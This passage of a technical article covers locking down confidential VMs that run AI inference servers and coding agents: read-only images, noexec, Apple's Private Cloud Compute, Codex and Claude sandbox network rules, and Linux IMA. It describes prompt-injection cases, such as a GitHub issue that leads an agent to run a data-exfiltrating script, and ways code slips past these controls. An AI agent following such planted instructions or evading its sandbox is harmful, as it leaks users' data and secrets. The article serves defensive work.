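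The root hash covers the file system's structure as well as the contents of files, so the host cannot add, remove or rename a file unnoticed. The host also cannot swap the disk unnoticed after a verifier has approved the guest, because the checks continue as long as the guest reads from the disk.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, lacked this protection for the virtual machine it uses on a Mac. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), the software did not validate the contents of the virtual machine's image before using it. An attacker who got into the Mac once could add code to the image, and that code would run inside the virtual machine the next time the user worked with the agent. The advisory recommends dm-verity or a similar feature for single files, and a read-only root with a separate layer for writes.

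### The writable layer above the image

dm-verity protects the image but does not stop a program in the container from changing what runs later. Containers normally combine the read-only image layers with a writable layer on top. If a program edits a Python file from the image, Linux copies the file to the writable layer and changes the copy. Later reads return the copy, while the original stays intact and still passes every check.

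With the Kubernetes setting readOnlyRootFilesystem, such an edit fails, and so does installing a package in the usual system folder. Few AI programs work without any writable storage, however, so the operator has to mount some separately:

| Writable place | Why a server or agent needs it | Code that may end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary folder | libraries unpack and compile files there | scripts and compiled libraries |
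| Model cache | the server downloads models to it | Python files from the repository |
| Kernel caches | the server saves compiled GPU kernels | kernels and driver stubs |
| Shared memory | worker processes exchange data through it | normally none |
| Home directory | programs keep settings and logins there | packages installed for one user |
| Workspace | a coding agent edits and tests a project there | anything |

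A container with a read-only root can still install and run new packages if its home directory is writable. Suppose the start script that installs LiteLLM runs in such a container. Outside a virtual environment, pip installs into a folder under the home directory when the usual package folder is read-only. Python also searches that folder for packages and processes any .pth files in it. A pod started at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026 would therefore still have run the credential stealer.

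Writable storage also slows a confidential VM somewhat, because the guest has to encrypt whatever it stores on the host's disks. In Johnson and colleagues' processor benchmarks, the most disk-intensive program slowed down by 38%, which they attribute to the encrypted scratch space. Keeping temporary files in memory avoids this but leaves less memory for the server.

### What noexec refuses

An operator can mount the writable folders with the option noexec. The kernel then blocks programs stored there from starting and blocks files there from being loaded into a process as executable code, which is how programs use shared libraries. A compiled program that an agent downloads there will not start, and Python cannot import a compiled extension from there.

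The noexec mount option does not stop the Python interpreter from running a script. The kernel starts the interpreter, which passes because it is in the measured image. The interpreter then reads the script as text, and noexec does not restrict reading. The same is true of shell scripts, JavaScript and a skill's instructions. Recent Linux kernels offer a check for scripts, but it works only if the interpreter requests it. The noexec option also does not cover machine code that a program generates in its own memory.

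The noexec option blocks only some GPU code. Triton's driver stubs are shared libraries, so they will not load from a noexec cache, and a server that needs them to compile its kernels at startup will fail. A cubin, the GPU's own binary, is only data to the CPU, so a process can read it from a noexec folder and pass it to the driver. The option therefore does not by itself keep out an altered kernel.

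### Enforcing the setting inside the guest

In Kubernetes, the read-only setting is part of the specification that the host passes to the guest agent, so a malicious host can leave it out. Johnson and colleagues assume a host that can tamper with this specification, including which folders it mounts and where. If the guest agent accepts the altered specification without checking it, the container starts with a writable root, and the attestation evidence is the same as if the host had followed the operator's instructions.

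The measured policy must therefore require the read-only root. This is worth confirming, because Johnson and colleagues do not name this setting among the details that their policy checks before a container starts. The policy must also restrict mounts. Otherwise the host could leave the root read-only and mount its own volume over the folder where Python looks for packages, hiding the genuine files without changing them.

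### Apple's list of permitted code

dm-verity protects one disk, and noexec goes by where a file is stored. Apple's servers go by the code itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, explains that all code on a server must be in a trust cache, a list of hashes signed by Apple and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list in a way that prevents any change while the server runs.

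Apple describes the lookup in its documentation for the Mac. Signing a program or library produces a summary called a code directory, and the trust cache is a sorted list of the hashes of these summaries. When a program starts, or a running program loads more executable code, the system hashes the code directory and looks for the result in the list. On a PCC server, code that is not listed cannot run, wherever it is stored.

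Apple also bars JIT mappings, the areas of memory in which a program can write new machine code and then execute it. Noexec does not block these. There is no remote shell, and staff cannot switch on the developer mode that would allow debugging. The servers have a writable data volume, but they encrypt it with random keys that they replace at every reboot, so the old contents become unreadable.

Outsiders can check which software Private Cloud Compute runs. Apple publishes the measurements of every release in an append-only log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first, so a device may trust a release before outside researchers can examine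 it.

Private Cloud Compute is also hard to examine. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that nobody outside can rebuild the binaries to compare them. When they overwrote the signature in an access token with zeros, the live service still processed the request, although Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature. The check seems to be switched off. An attacker would still need a second, valid token, so this did not open the service to everyone, but readers of the published code cannot tell from it which parts are active.

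### Settings that the attestation did not cover

Even when a server can run only a fixed list of programs, an attacker may be able to change the files those programs read. In 2026 Apple repaired a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, that let an attacker write files to a PCC server's data volume during startup. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that a researcher used it to add a settings file for a logging service. The service was genuine Apple software already on the server, and it started when the file was present. It then sent records of AI requests to an address the researcher controlled.

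The records contained details such as app identifiers, token counts and response times. No unlisted program ran, so the trust cache blocked nothing. The attestation covered the installed software but not the settings file, so a modified server could look identical to a clean one. The researcher tested this only in the simulated server that Apple provides for research. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network, and PCC release 5E290.3 fixes the flaw.

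Some PCC settings are meant to change while a server runs. Apple's security guide for PCC has a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties" and an appendix on the services that use them, according to its contents page as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. So although no code can be added to PCC at runtime, some of what determines the code's behavior can change.

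### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began running part of PCC on Google's servers. These have NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, and they handle the most demanding tasks, including those where a model uses tools. The original servers remain in use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the core requirements as unchanged. In it, Apple promises to publish all binaries, but it planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

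The announcement does not mention trust caches or the ban on JIT mappings. Apple has documented both for its own hardware, but the Google servers may not have these protections in the same form. Apple does commit to treating every component on the Google servers, from the firmware to the application, as part of what users must trust and researchers can inspect. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) counts the additional independent hardware roots as a benefit but objects that users now depend on more vendors, firmware and supply chains.

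### Python servers and coding agents under Apple's rules

Apple could adopt such strict rules because it controls the hardware, the operating system, the server software and the devices that connect. It wrote a new machine-learning stack in Swift instead of adapting an existing server. Apple says it chose Swift for memory safety, but a compiled language also suits a trust cache because the whole program ends up in files that the cache can list. The rules make daily operation harder, because engineers investigating a failure have no shell or general-purpose log, only records in formats Apple approved beforehand.

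A Python server could run under a trust cache, but the cache would cover only the interpreter and every compiled library. The system does not treat Python files as executable code, so the interpreter could still run any script it could read, just as it can on a noexec mount. To extend the guarantee to scripts, an operator would have to keep them all on a protected disk and prevent the interpreter from reading any others.

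vLLM would meet a second obstacle, because it compiles code when it starts. The system would refuse a freshly generated driver stub, which is not on the list. With a complete set of ready-made kernels and stubs, the server might work. The ban on JIT mappings would not necessarily stop the GPU driver from producing new GPU code, since the CPU never executes it.

A coding agent writes programs, compiles them and runs tests, but a trust cache would reject every program it compiled. Allowing Python scripts would let the agent do some of this work, but the attestation would then identify the interpreter and not the code the agent wrote. An agent with a fixed set of tools suits a read-only system better. The contents page of Apple's guide lists a "PCC Agent" that coordinates tool calls across servers, but does not indicate whether it runs on Apple's hardware or Google's.

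Operators can also keep the model and the decryption keys in a strict virtual machine and run the agent's new programs in a separate one. Apple uses a similar separation on Google Cloud, where attested keys stay in a dedicated confidential VM that receives no outside input. This makes it harder for a bad program to reach the keys, but the program can still misuse any data the agent gives it.

### Moving a vLLM deployment into its image

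Most operators will use the milder remedy. Suppose a company wants to apply it to an ordinary server that runs vLLM with the Llama 3.1 8B model on NVIDIA GPUs in a confidential container. At startup, the server installs a plugin with pip, downloads the model from the Hugging Face Hub, fetches FlashInfer's binaries and compiles the rest of its kernels. The company wants a read-only root and as little late-loaded code as possible.

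| Piece | Where it can go | Size | Startup | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and its dependencies | image | up to several gigabytes | no installation | new image per version |
| Model settings and tokenizer files | image | small | no download | new image per change |
| Weights | separate dm-verity disk | about 16 GB, plus 0.13 GB of hashes | hashing while loading | new root hash, same image |
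| FlashInfer's binaries | image | 447.5 MB for version 0.6.12 | no download | must match FlashInfer's version |
| Compiled model and Triton kernels | image, for a known GPU and settings | one cache per GPU type | much less compilation | rebuild after most changes |
| Temporary files and shared memory | must stay writable | uses memory | none | none |

The plugin and settings files are the easiest to move into the image. Moving them takes up space there but makes startup faster and removes two ways for new Python code to arrive. The model needs no Python files from its repository, because vLLM supports it directly.

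The weights could go in the image too, but this is awkward in Confidential Containers, where each new guest pulls the image. A separate disk avoids the repeated downloads, since the host can keep a copy and attach it to every guest, which then reads blocks as needed. dm-verity has to hash all 16 GB of weights as the server loads them. At an assumed 1 GB per second, this takes 16 seconds, some of which can overlap with reading the disk.

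Johnson and colleagues used a different kind of disk, an encrypted remote volume, to hold the model in their test with NVIDIA's inference server. A helper container obtained a key after attestation and mounted the volume, and the inference container needed no changes. Encryption keeps the model secret from the host, which plain dm-verity does not. But the volume's integrity check depends on a secret key, so it accepts anything a key holder has written, including an older version that the host has put back. A dm-verity root hash in the measured configuration identifies one exact set of weights. A company with a secret model can get both protections by encrypting a disk that also has a dm-verity tree.

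The compiled kernels are the hardest piece to move. The company has to run the server once on the same type of GPU with the same settings and copy the resulting cache into the image, so the build system needs a GPU. Two builds may also produce different images, because Triton can choose a different kernel each time it compares the speed of candidate kernels. An outside auditor then cannot rebuild the image and expect the same digest. However, reusing compiled code nearly halved startup time in Red Hat's test with this model.

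Once the cache is in the image, the company can mount all remaining writable places with noexec, because the driver stubs load from the image. If a later setting or a new GPU requires a kernel that the cache lacks, the server will probably fail when it tries to load a new stub. Some operators will find that too fragile and keep a writable cache that allows execution. Their server then tolerates changes, but its evidence does not cover everything in the cache folder.

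Updates become slower in either case. An operator who installed each fix for vLLM's three remote-code flaws would have upgraded three times. Each upgrade now requires a new image, a new run on every GPU type to fill the cache, and new reference values at every verifier. Until the verifiers have those values, they will reject the repaired server and keep accepting the vulnerable one.

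## Restricting the network: OpenAI's Codex environments

A coding agent needs a folder where it can write and run new files, so a read-only root cannot keep out all new code. An operator can also block the network access through which code arrives. For example, the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has applied one network rule while packages install and another while the agent works.

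### Two phases with different rules

When a user submits a task, Codex prepares a container with a copy of the user's repository and runs a setup script, which can install packages. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, this script has full internet access. The agent then starts work with internet access off by default. The user can turn it on, either without limits or only for domains on an allowlist. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this a "two-phase runtime model". On a user's own computer, Codex also runs commands without network access unless the user allows it.

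These rules date from before OpenAI relaunched the cloud version at the end of September 2026. VeitB (2026) announced the relaunch on the company's forum in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*. Users now prepare and publish a reusable environment, and each new task starts from a copy of its files. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes network access as configurable but gives no default. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) advises starting with a "Package managers" preset or a list of custom domains. Users of the new version should check the setting rather than assume that the agent starts offline, especially since OpenAI's Agents API, which developers use to run agents from their own software, starts agents with network access by default.

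Anthropic applies the same network rule during and after setup in cloud sessions for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, a new environment can reach package registries and other listed domains. If the user turns access off, package installs in the setup script also fail.

| Environment | Agent's default access | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud before the relaunch | off | allowlist; unrestricted |
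| Codex on the user's computer | off for the commands it runs | allowlist; unrestricted |
| OpenAI's Agents API sandbox | unrestricted | off; 1 to 100 exact domain names |
| Anthropic's cloud sessions | package registries and other listed domains | off; custom list; unrestricted |

### What a closed network stops

With the network closed, a download fails no matter which program attempts it. An npx command cannot fetch a new release of an MCP server, a skill cannot fetch its instructions from a website, and vLLM cannot import a Python file that a model's owner added yesterday. The operator doesn't have to find every fetch beforehand, because any fetch they miss will fail.

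A closed network also keeps stolen data from leaving. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue that asks the agent to run a supposedly broken script. The script sends the text of the user's latest commit to an outside website. An offline agent may still run the script, but the script can't send the commit out of the container.

This protection begins only after setup. In the older Codex design, the setup script could read the user's secrets, and Codex removed them before the agent started. A malicious package that ran during setup, such as LiteLLM's credential stealer, would therefore have had access to both the secrets and an open network. Anthropic keeps a class of "network secrets" outside the virtual machine. A proxy adds them to requests for particular websites after those requests leave the machine, but never to requests from the setup script. A malicious package that runs after setup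 could still make requests that use a key, but it couldn't copy the key.

### Packages that stay after setup

Closing the network does not remove packages that are already installed. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that the older version of Codex kept the result of a setup script for up to 12 hours and reused it for new tasks. Suppose a script ran "pip install litellm" at 10:45 UTC on 24 March 2026 and received the malicious version 1.82.7. New tasks could have started with that version until 22:45, more than nine hours after PyPI quarantined it, unless a maintenance script replaced it first. Anthropic reuses a snapshot for about seven days.

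In the relaunched Codex Cloud, an existing task keeps its own files and installed tools even after the user publishes a repaired environment, according to CodeReport Global. The user therefore has to deal with existing tasks separately.

The end of setup would be a good time to measure the environment. In a confidential VM with the same two phases, measured code could close the network, hash every installed file and extend a runtime register with the result before the agent starts. With a log of the hashes, a verifier could tell which packages the agent started with, and no later download could add to them. The network has to close before the hashing begins, or a program could pass the check and then fetch another file.

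### What an allowlist lets through

An allowlist restricts which servers a program can contact, but not what those servers send. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has 71 domains, including those of PyPI, npm and GitHub, and Anthropic's default list also covers all three. Either list would let pip install a malicious release from PyPI. Neither includes the Hugging Face Hub, so a user who needs a model from it has to allow the entire Hub.

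Anthropic's list allows any address ending in amazonaws.com or r2.cloudflarestorage.com, where anyone can rent storage, so an attacker could host a program there or receive stolen files. For Codex, OpenAI also offers an option to allow only the web request methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to fetch data. This blocks ordinary uploads but not downloads, and a program can still leak a stolen password by putting it in the address of a GET request if the attacker can read the receiving server's log.

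The agent's tools may bypass the restricted network. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, remote MCP servers connect from OpenAI's service, not from the agent's sandbox. Anthropic likewise routes MCP connector traffic through its own servers, outside the allowlist. An agent in an offline sandbox can therefore still receive planted instructions from a remote tool and send it data. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes also require unrestricted network access for local MCP servers that the agent starts with a command such as npx, so a developer who uses one has to give up the allowlist.

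An agent can also write and run its own programs without downloading anything, which is much of a coding agent's job. An inference server does the same when it compiles its own GPU kernels. A closed network confines such code, but a verifier still can't identify it. Proving that the code stays confined requires more than a firewall, and research designs such as Omega address that problem.

### A firewall that a verifier can check

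All outbound traffic from OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud environments passes through a proxy that the vendor runs. This is enough for a customer who trusts the vendor. With a confidential VM, however, the host would run the proxy, and the customer does not trust the host.

Suppose a verifier approves a guest at 10:00 because the cloud operator has promised a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic except to PyPI. At 10:05 the host removes the firewall. The launch digest, policy hash and runtime registers stay the same, because the firewall was not part of the guest. They would also be the same if the host had never installed it.

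The attestation covers the rule only if software inside the guest enforces it and the measurement includes both that software and its settings. A start script in the image could load the allowlist rules into the Linux kernel's firewall before launching the server, and the image digest would then cover the allowlist. The script must stop if it can't load the rules, and the server and agent must run without the administrator rights needed to change them.

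Putting this script in the server's own container is safer than using a separate one. In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, for example, the host could leave out a container that only sets up the firewall.

A list of permitted network addresses also gives less protection when the host is hostile than it does in an ordinary data centre, because the host carries every packet and can impersonate any address on the list. A malicious program in the guest could send stolen data unencrypted to a permitted address, and the host could read it on the way. To prevent this, the guest can allow only one program, a small measured proxy, to open outside connections. The proxy makes each encrypted connection itself and checks the server's certificate against authorities listed in the image, so the check fails if the host redirects the connection.

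Certificate checks also help because a domain name's address can change at any moment. When Codex runs on a user's computer, it looks up each domain name and blocks those that lead to private addresses. OpenAI warns that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises adding a lower-level control if an attacker might manipulate the lookups.

Several existing designs supply parts of such a firewall:

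- OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex with a script, init-firewall.sh, that applies an allowlist. An operator could include it in a measured image, though OpenAI describes the firewall as a starting point.
- On Linux, Codex restricts commands with bubblewrap, which gives a program a limited view of the system, and seccomp, which filters its requests to the kernel. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, includes an example of sandboxing an MCP server. A container's settings can prevent this sandbox from working, in which case OpenAI advises turning it off and relying on the container. The guest then needs its own firewall.
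- The measured policies of Parma and Confidential Containers can require an image and start command that set up a firewall, though Parma's policy does not itself restrict a program's outbound connections.

The operator has to combine these parts. OpenAI also lets customers run an agent's sandbox on a machine they supply, which could be a confidential VM, and lists the OpenAI servers that machine must reach. OpenAI has customers install Codex there using the npm tag "alpha", but a measured image should include a fixed version.

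### Closing the network on a vLLM server

Consider a confidential VM that runs vLLM and an agent that uses it as its model. The start script installs a plugin and downloads the model, and the agent starts its MCP servers with npx and installs skills from ClawHub. An operator who closes the network would have to replace five sources:

| Source | What needs it | What happens when it is closed | Replacement |
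|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | pip; MCP servers started with uvx | the install fails, and the script stops or continues without the plugin | packages in the image, or a local folder of wheels |
| Hugging Face Hub | model settings, weights, Python files and Hub kernels | vLLM cannot load a model that is not already on disk | a local model folder and HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 |
| NVIDIA's server for FlashInfer | ready-made GPU kernels | vLLM may choose another attention kernel; FlashInfer cannot load binaries it has to download | flashinfer-cubin in the image, or a mirror |
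| npm | MCP servers started with npx | a server that is not in the cache does not start | servers installed in the image |
| ClawHub | new skills and updates | the agent keeps the skills it has | reviewed skills in the image |

With these replacements, the guest can start without any outbound connection. To install wheels from a local folder, pip needs "--no-index", which stops it from contacting PyPI, and "--find-links" with the folder's location. The folder must be in the image or on a dm-verity disk, or pip must check the wheels against a measured lock file.

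Offline settings affect only the programs that read them, so they do not replace a firewall. For example, a skill could still fetch a file with curl when HF_HUB_OFFLINE is set. The settings are useful alongside a firewall because they make programs look for a local copy immediately instead of waiting for a connection to fail.

Finding every source may take several test runs. PyPI alone uses two domains, pypi.org for the index and files.pythonhosted.org for the packages. In the Agents API, every domain a server redirects a request to needs its own entry. GitHub's Copilot coding agent adds a warning to the pull request when its firewall blocks something, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). An operator can get similar information by logging refused connections during a test. The log is most useful for failures that do not stop the server, such as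 vLLM's switch to another attention kernel.

A mirror is the usual compromise when an agent must install packages as it works. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary web requests from user code but let pip and npm install packages through internal proxies. In a confidential VM, packages from a host-run mirror still need pinned hashes. FlashInfer's downloads already have pinned hashes if the FlashInfer package is in the measured image.

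If the model accepts images, vLLM can also open connections later, when users send it the web addresses of pictures to fetch. Without restrictions, a user could make the server contact internal services, including the cloud metadata service. The vLLM project recommends limiting these requests with `--allowed-media-domains` and setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0, so that a permitted site cannot redirect the server elsewhere.

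Blocking outbound traffic also leaves inbound requests open. vLLM's server has an endpoint, /update_weights, that can replace the model's weights, and the server's API key does not protect it. An attacker who can reach it may be able to change the model without the guest downloading anything. vLLM recommends putting the server behind a proxy that forwards only the requests users need. In a confidential VM, that proxy also has to run inside the guest.

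vLLM's demonstration code interpreter needs particular care. It is off by default, but the option "--tool-server demo" enables it together with a web browser tool. The interpreter runs Python code that the model writes, in a Docker container without network isolation by default. The container inherits the network settings of the machine running Docker, which here is the confidential VM. The code may therefore be able to reach the internet and the unprotected ports through which vLLM's own processes communicate. vLLM advises operators to consider a custom sandbox with stricter isolation in production. An operator can keep the other demonstration tools and disable the interpreter by leaving "code_interpreter" out of the setting VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS.

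## Measuring files as they run: Linux IMA in a confidential VM

An agent allowed to install packages from PyPI could receive any release PyPI offers, and a verifier cannot tell from the firewall's rules which one the agent got. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), available since version 2.6.30, can record this by hashing files as programs run or read them and logging the hashes. If IMA also extends a runtime register with each log entry, a remote verifier can check that nobody has altered the log.

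### From a policy rule to the verifier

IMA follows a policy, a list of rules that each combine an action with one or more conditions. This rule measures every program that the kernel starts:

measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC

The word after "func=" names a hook, a point in the kernel's code where IMA can act before a file operation happens. Three of the hooks in the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* matter most for runtime-fetched code. BPRM_CHECK covers starting a program. MMAP_CHECK covers mapping a file into memory as executable code, which is how programs load shared libraries. FILE_CHECK covers opening a file, for instance to read it. Rules can select files by owner, user or file system, but not by path, because the same file can have several paths.

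When a container starts Python under this rule, the steps are:

1. The kernel prepares to start /usr/bin/python3 and calls the hook.
2. IMA finds the first "measure" rule that matches and hashes the file. By this point, no other program can modify it.
3. IMA adds an entry to its log in kernel memory. The entry contains the file's hash, its path, and a template hash computed from both.
4. IMA extends a runtime register with the template hash. On a machine with a TPM, this is normally PCR 10.
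5. The kernel starts Python.

Later, the verifier sends the guest a random number. The guest returns the log and a signed quote containing that number and the current register values. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, recomputes each template hash, and repeats the extensions. If the result equals the register value in the quote, the log is genuine.

IMA may add log entries during attestation, so in the exchange that *Trim N entries of IMA event logs* describes, the guest obtains the quote before reading the log. The verifier replays the log until it reaches the quoted value and leaves any remaining entries for the next quote.

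The verifier then looks up each file's hash in its list of reference values. It should not rely on the path, which the IMA documentation calls only a hint, because malware can use any file name. Unless a file changes, the log has only one entry for it even if many programs open it, so the verifier can learn that a program opened the file but not how often.

### A log with three entries

Suppose a container's image includes Python, and its start script downloads a plugin into the folder /data. The plugin consists of a compiled library, fast.so, and a Python module, helper.py. Python starts, loads the library and imports the module. If the three files have the hashes *p*, *f* and *h*, a complete log would extend the register like this:

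t1 = Hash(p || "/usr/bin/python3"), R1 = Hash(0 || t1)
t2 = Hash(f || "/data/fast.so"), R2 = Hash(R1 || t2)
t3 = Hash(h || "/data/helper.py"), R3 = Hash(R2 || t3)

This leaves out the entries from earlier in the boot and some formatting that IMA includes in the template hash. Whether all three entries appear depends on the policy:

| File | Hook | Execution rules alone | With a rule for file reads |
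|---|---|---|---|
| python3 | BPRM_CHECK | recorded | recorded |
| fast.so | MMAP_CHECK | recorded | recorded |
| helper.py | FILE_CHECK | missing | recorded |

Under execution rules alone, the register ends at R2 no matter what helper.py contains. If the plugin's publisher adds a line that steals API keys, *h* changes, but the log and the register do not.

IMA's built-in "tcb" policy has a rule for reads, which the Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* lists with the others:

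measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0

The last condition limits the rule to files that the root user reads. Many containers run their programs as an ordinary user for safety, and in those containers the third entry is missing again. The operator has to remove the condition or add a rule for the container's user.

The tcb policy also skips tmpfs, an in-memory file system that often holds the temporary folder. If the start script had saved helper.py there, IMA would not have recorded it even if root had read it. The exception originally covered programs started from tmpfs too. Zohar (2024), in *ima: limit the builtin 'tcb' dont_measure tmpfs policy rule*, proposed limiting it to file reads. An operator who keeps temporary files in memory to avoid disk encryption therefore needs a custom policy to measure them.

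In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious code was in proxy_server.py and litellm_init.pth, which Python reads as text, so execution rules alone would have produced the same log entries for the two versions of LiteLLM. A read rule that covered the container's user would have recorded the .pth file's hash before Python ran any code in it.

### Recording a file or refusing it

Measurement never blocks a file, so the credential stealer would have run even with the read rule in place. It could have sent its data out before the verifier next checked the log.

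Regular checks shorten this delay. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a design for renting physical servers in which each server periodically sends new measurements to an attestation service that the customer can run. The service raises an alert if a hash is not on the customer's list. Bolted uses the open-source verifier Keylime, which can also exclude a machine that fails attestation from its cluster. For a confidential VM, the verifier can also withhold decryption keys until the log includes the expected packages, but it cannot take back a key it has already released.

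Appraisal can stop the file from running. An "appraise" rule makes IMA compare a file with the hash or signature stored in its security.ima attribute. In "enforce" mode, the kernel refuses the operation if the two don't match. Some kernels accept boot settings that only log a failure, turn appraisal off, or replace the stored hash with the file's current one. The kernel's command line is normally part of the launch measurement, so a verifier can rule out these settings.

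A stored hash is weak evidence that anyone approved the file, because IMA can automatically create one for a new file. The condition "appraise_type=imasig" makes IMA accept only signatures. An operator can then sign the approved files with a key kept outside the guest, and a downloaded program without a signature will not start.

Packages on PyPI don't come with these signatures, so the operator has to obtain and sign the files in advance. It may then be simpler to put them in the image. Signing makes sense for files that change more often than the image, since a newly signed plugin doesn't require a new image digest. But IMA also accepts an older signed version with a known flaw unless the operator revokes it, so the verifier still needs the log to learn which version ran.

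### IMA on Intel TDX

The standard kernel's IMA code extends registers in a TPM, but a TDX guest may not have a TPM. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a version that uses TDX's runtime registers instead. Intel added a driver for these registers and a function, ima_rtmr_extend, that replaces the step of extending the TPM. It also switched the template hashes from SHA-1 to SHA-384, the only hash function the TDX registers support. IMA's hooks and policy rules stay the same.

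The guest sends the log and a TDX quote to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online attestation service, which checks them against the customer's reference values. IMA also measures the client program that collects this evidence, so the service can detect an altered client. Intel describes selecting the client by its path and owner, but IMA rules cannot specify a path, so an operator would have to select it by owner or file system.

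Intel warns in the same document that this code might never become part of the standard kernel. Linux 6.16 added files through which ordinary programs can extend the TDX registers, but IMA does not use them. Shortly after the kernel's developers submitted that feature, Gong (2025) wrote in *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* that IMA "can only use TPM" and proposed a common interface for TPMs, Intel TDX and Huawei's VirtCCA.

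In the discussion that followed, Bottomley (2025) objected that Gong was building a parallel to the kernel's existing layer for confidential-computing registers, and said that IMA should use the existing layer. Zohar (2025), who maintains IMA, asked that the TPM remain the default so that existing guarantees would still hold. IMA's change history up to August 2026 shows no TDX support. Distributions can add their own support for such platforms, as openEuler did for VirtCCA with *IMA RoT*.

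On a TDX guest without a TPM, standard IMA can still keep its log, but no signed value covers it, so malware with root rights could remove the entries about itself before sending the log to the verifier. A separate program could extend a TDX register with each entry, but malware that had already started could stop that program first. In the discussion of Xing's *tsm: Unified Measurement Register ABI for TVMs*, Bottomley argued that adding a log entry and extending the register should be as close to a single step as possible, which is hard to do entirely outside the kernel.

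A vTPM is the practical choice for most operators. It works with unmodified IMA, and Intel also planned to support it. The vTPM has to run inside the confidential VM, because a host that ran it outside could reset its registers and replay any measurements.

### The interpreter gap

The missing entry for helper.py is an example of a wider problem with scripts. If a user types "./script.py", the kernel opens the script, finds the interpreter named on its first line, and starts that interpreter. IMA measures both files under its execution rules. If the user types "python script.py", the kernel starts only Python, which then opens the script as it would any text file, so IMA doesn't measure the script under those rules. Python opens every module it imports the same way.

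A read rule closes this gap but also records ordinary data, because the kernel cannot distinguish it from the files an interpreter will run. Since Linux 6.14, the interpreter can identify those files to the kernel by requesting a check before it runs them.

To check whether a script may run, an interpreter calls execveat, the system call that normally starts a program, with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel performs the checks it would make for a program, including the file's permissions and the noexec mount option, and returns the result without starting anything. *Script execution control* (Salaün, 2024) aims to apply the same restrictions to a script however the user starts it. A related patch, *ima: instantiate the bprm_creds_for_exec() hook* (Zohar, 2024), makes IMA measure and appraise the script during this check under IMA's execution rules.

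Linux 6.14 also added two secure bits, settings for a group of processes that specify how strict their interpreters should be. SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE requires an interpreter to run only files that pass the check. SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE requires it to refuse code that does not come from a file it can check. With both bits set, a cooperating Python would change the results as follows:

| How the code starts | What execution rules cover with ordinary Python | With a cooperating Python |
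|---|---|---|
| ./script.py | Python and the script | Python and the script |
| python script.py | Python only | Python and the script |
| python < script.py | Python only | Python and the script |
| an imported module | nothing new | the module, if Python also checks imports |
| python -c with code in the command | Python only | Python refuses to run the code |
| a script piped in from another program | Python only | Python refuses to run the code |

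The kernel cannot enforce any of this on an interpreter that ignores the bits, skips the check, or runs a script even after the check fails. One such interpreter is enough to reopen the gap, so an image with a modified Python would also need a modified shell, and the operator would have to modify or remove Perl and Node.js.

An attacker can get around the check by copying a script into memory and running it from there. Salaün answers that an attacker who can do this is already running code on the machine, so script control comes too late. That is reasonable for an ordinary server but less convincing for an agent, because planted instructions can lead the measured agent to write and run the code itself. The second secure bit would stop the agent from using "python -c", but coding agents routinely use such commands.

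Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a Linux security feature that can allow or refuse a file based on the protected disk it comes from, had the same gap. Huang (2025), in *ipe: add script enforcement mechanism with AT_EXECVE_CHECK*, explains that IPE could restrict the interpreter but not its scripts. The patch applies IPE's policy to any script that an interpreter checks with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. If Python ran this check and refused scripts that failed it, an operator could allow only scripts from a measured dm-verity disk, without listing their hashes. As with IMA, enforcement still depends on the interpreter.

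### Python's position

In the Python discussion forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a newcomer to the project suggested building the check into CPython, the standard Python interpreter. They had looked for similar work on other interpreters and found only an open issue for Perl.

The reply was that adding these checks to CPython was probably not "on the table currently", since users would expect them to be complete and the project lacks the staff to promise that. It recommended audit hooks instead, which are functions that Python calls before sensitive actions such as importing a module. A company can build its own interpreter that registers an audit hook before startup and have that hook call the kernel's check. The reply also offered to add any missing audit hooks.

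The thread led to no change in CPython. Salaün links to an experimental Python that uses an earlier version of the kernel feature, so the approach is workable. But operators should assume that the Python in an ordinary container image doesn't make the check.

A company that builds its own version will also have to deal with file permissions. The kernel's check fails for a file without execute permission, and pip installs most Python modules without it, so a strict interpreter would reject nearly every installed package until the operator changed the permissions.

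### Which code the hooks record

The table below shows IMA's coverage of runtime-fetched code with ordinary interpreters. Code that exists only in memory has its own row because it can belong to any of the five kinds.

| Code | Execution rules alone | Added by a rule for all file reads | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages installed at startup | compiled programs and libraries | Python and .pth files | |
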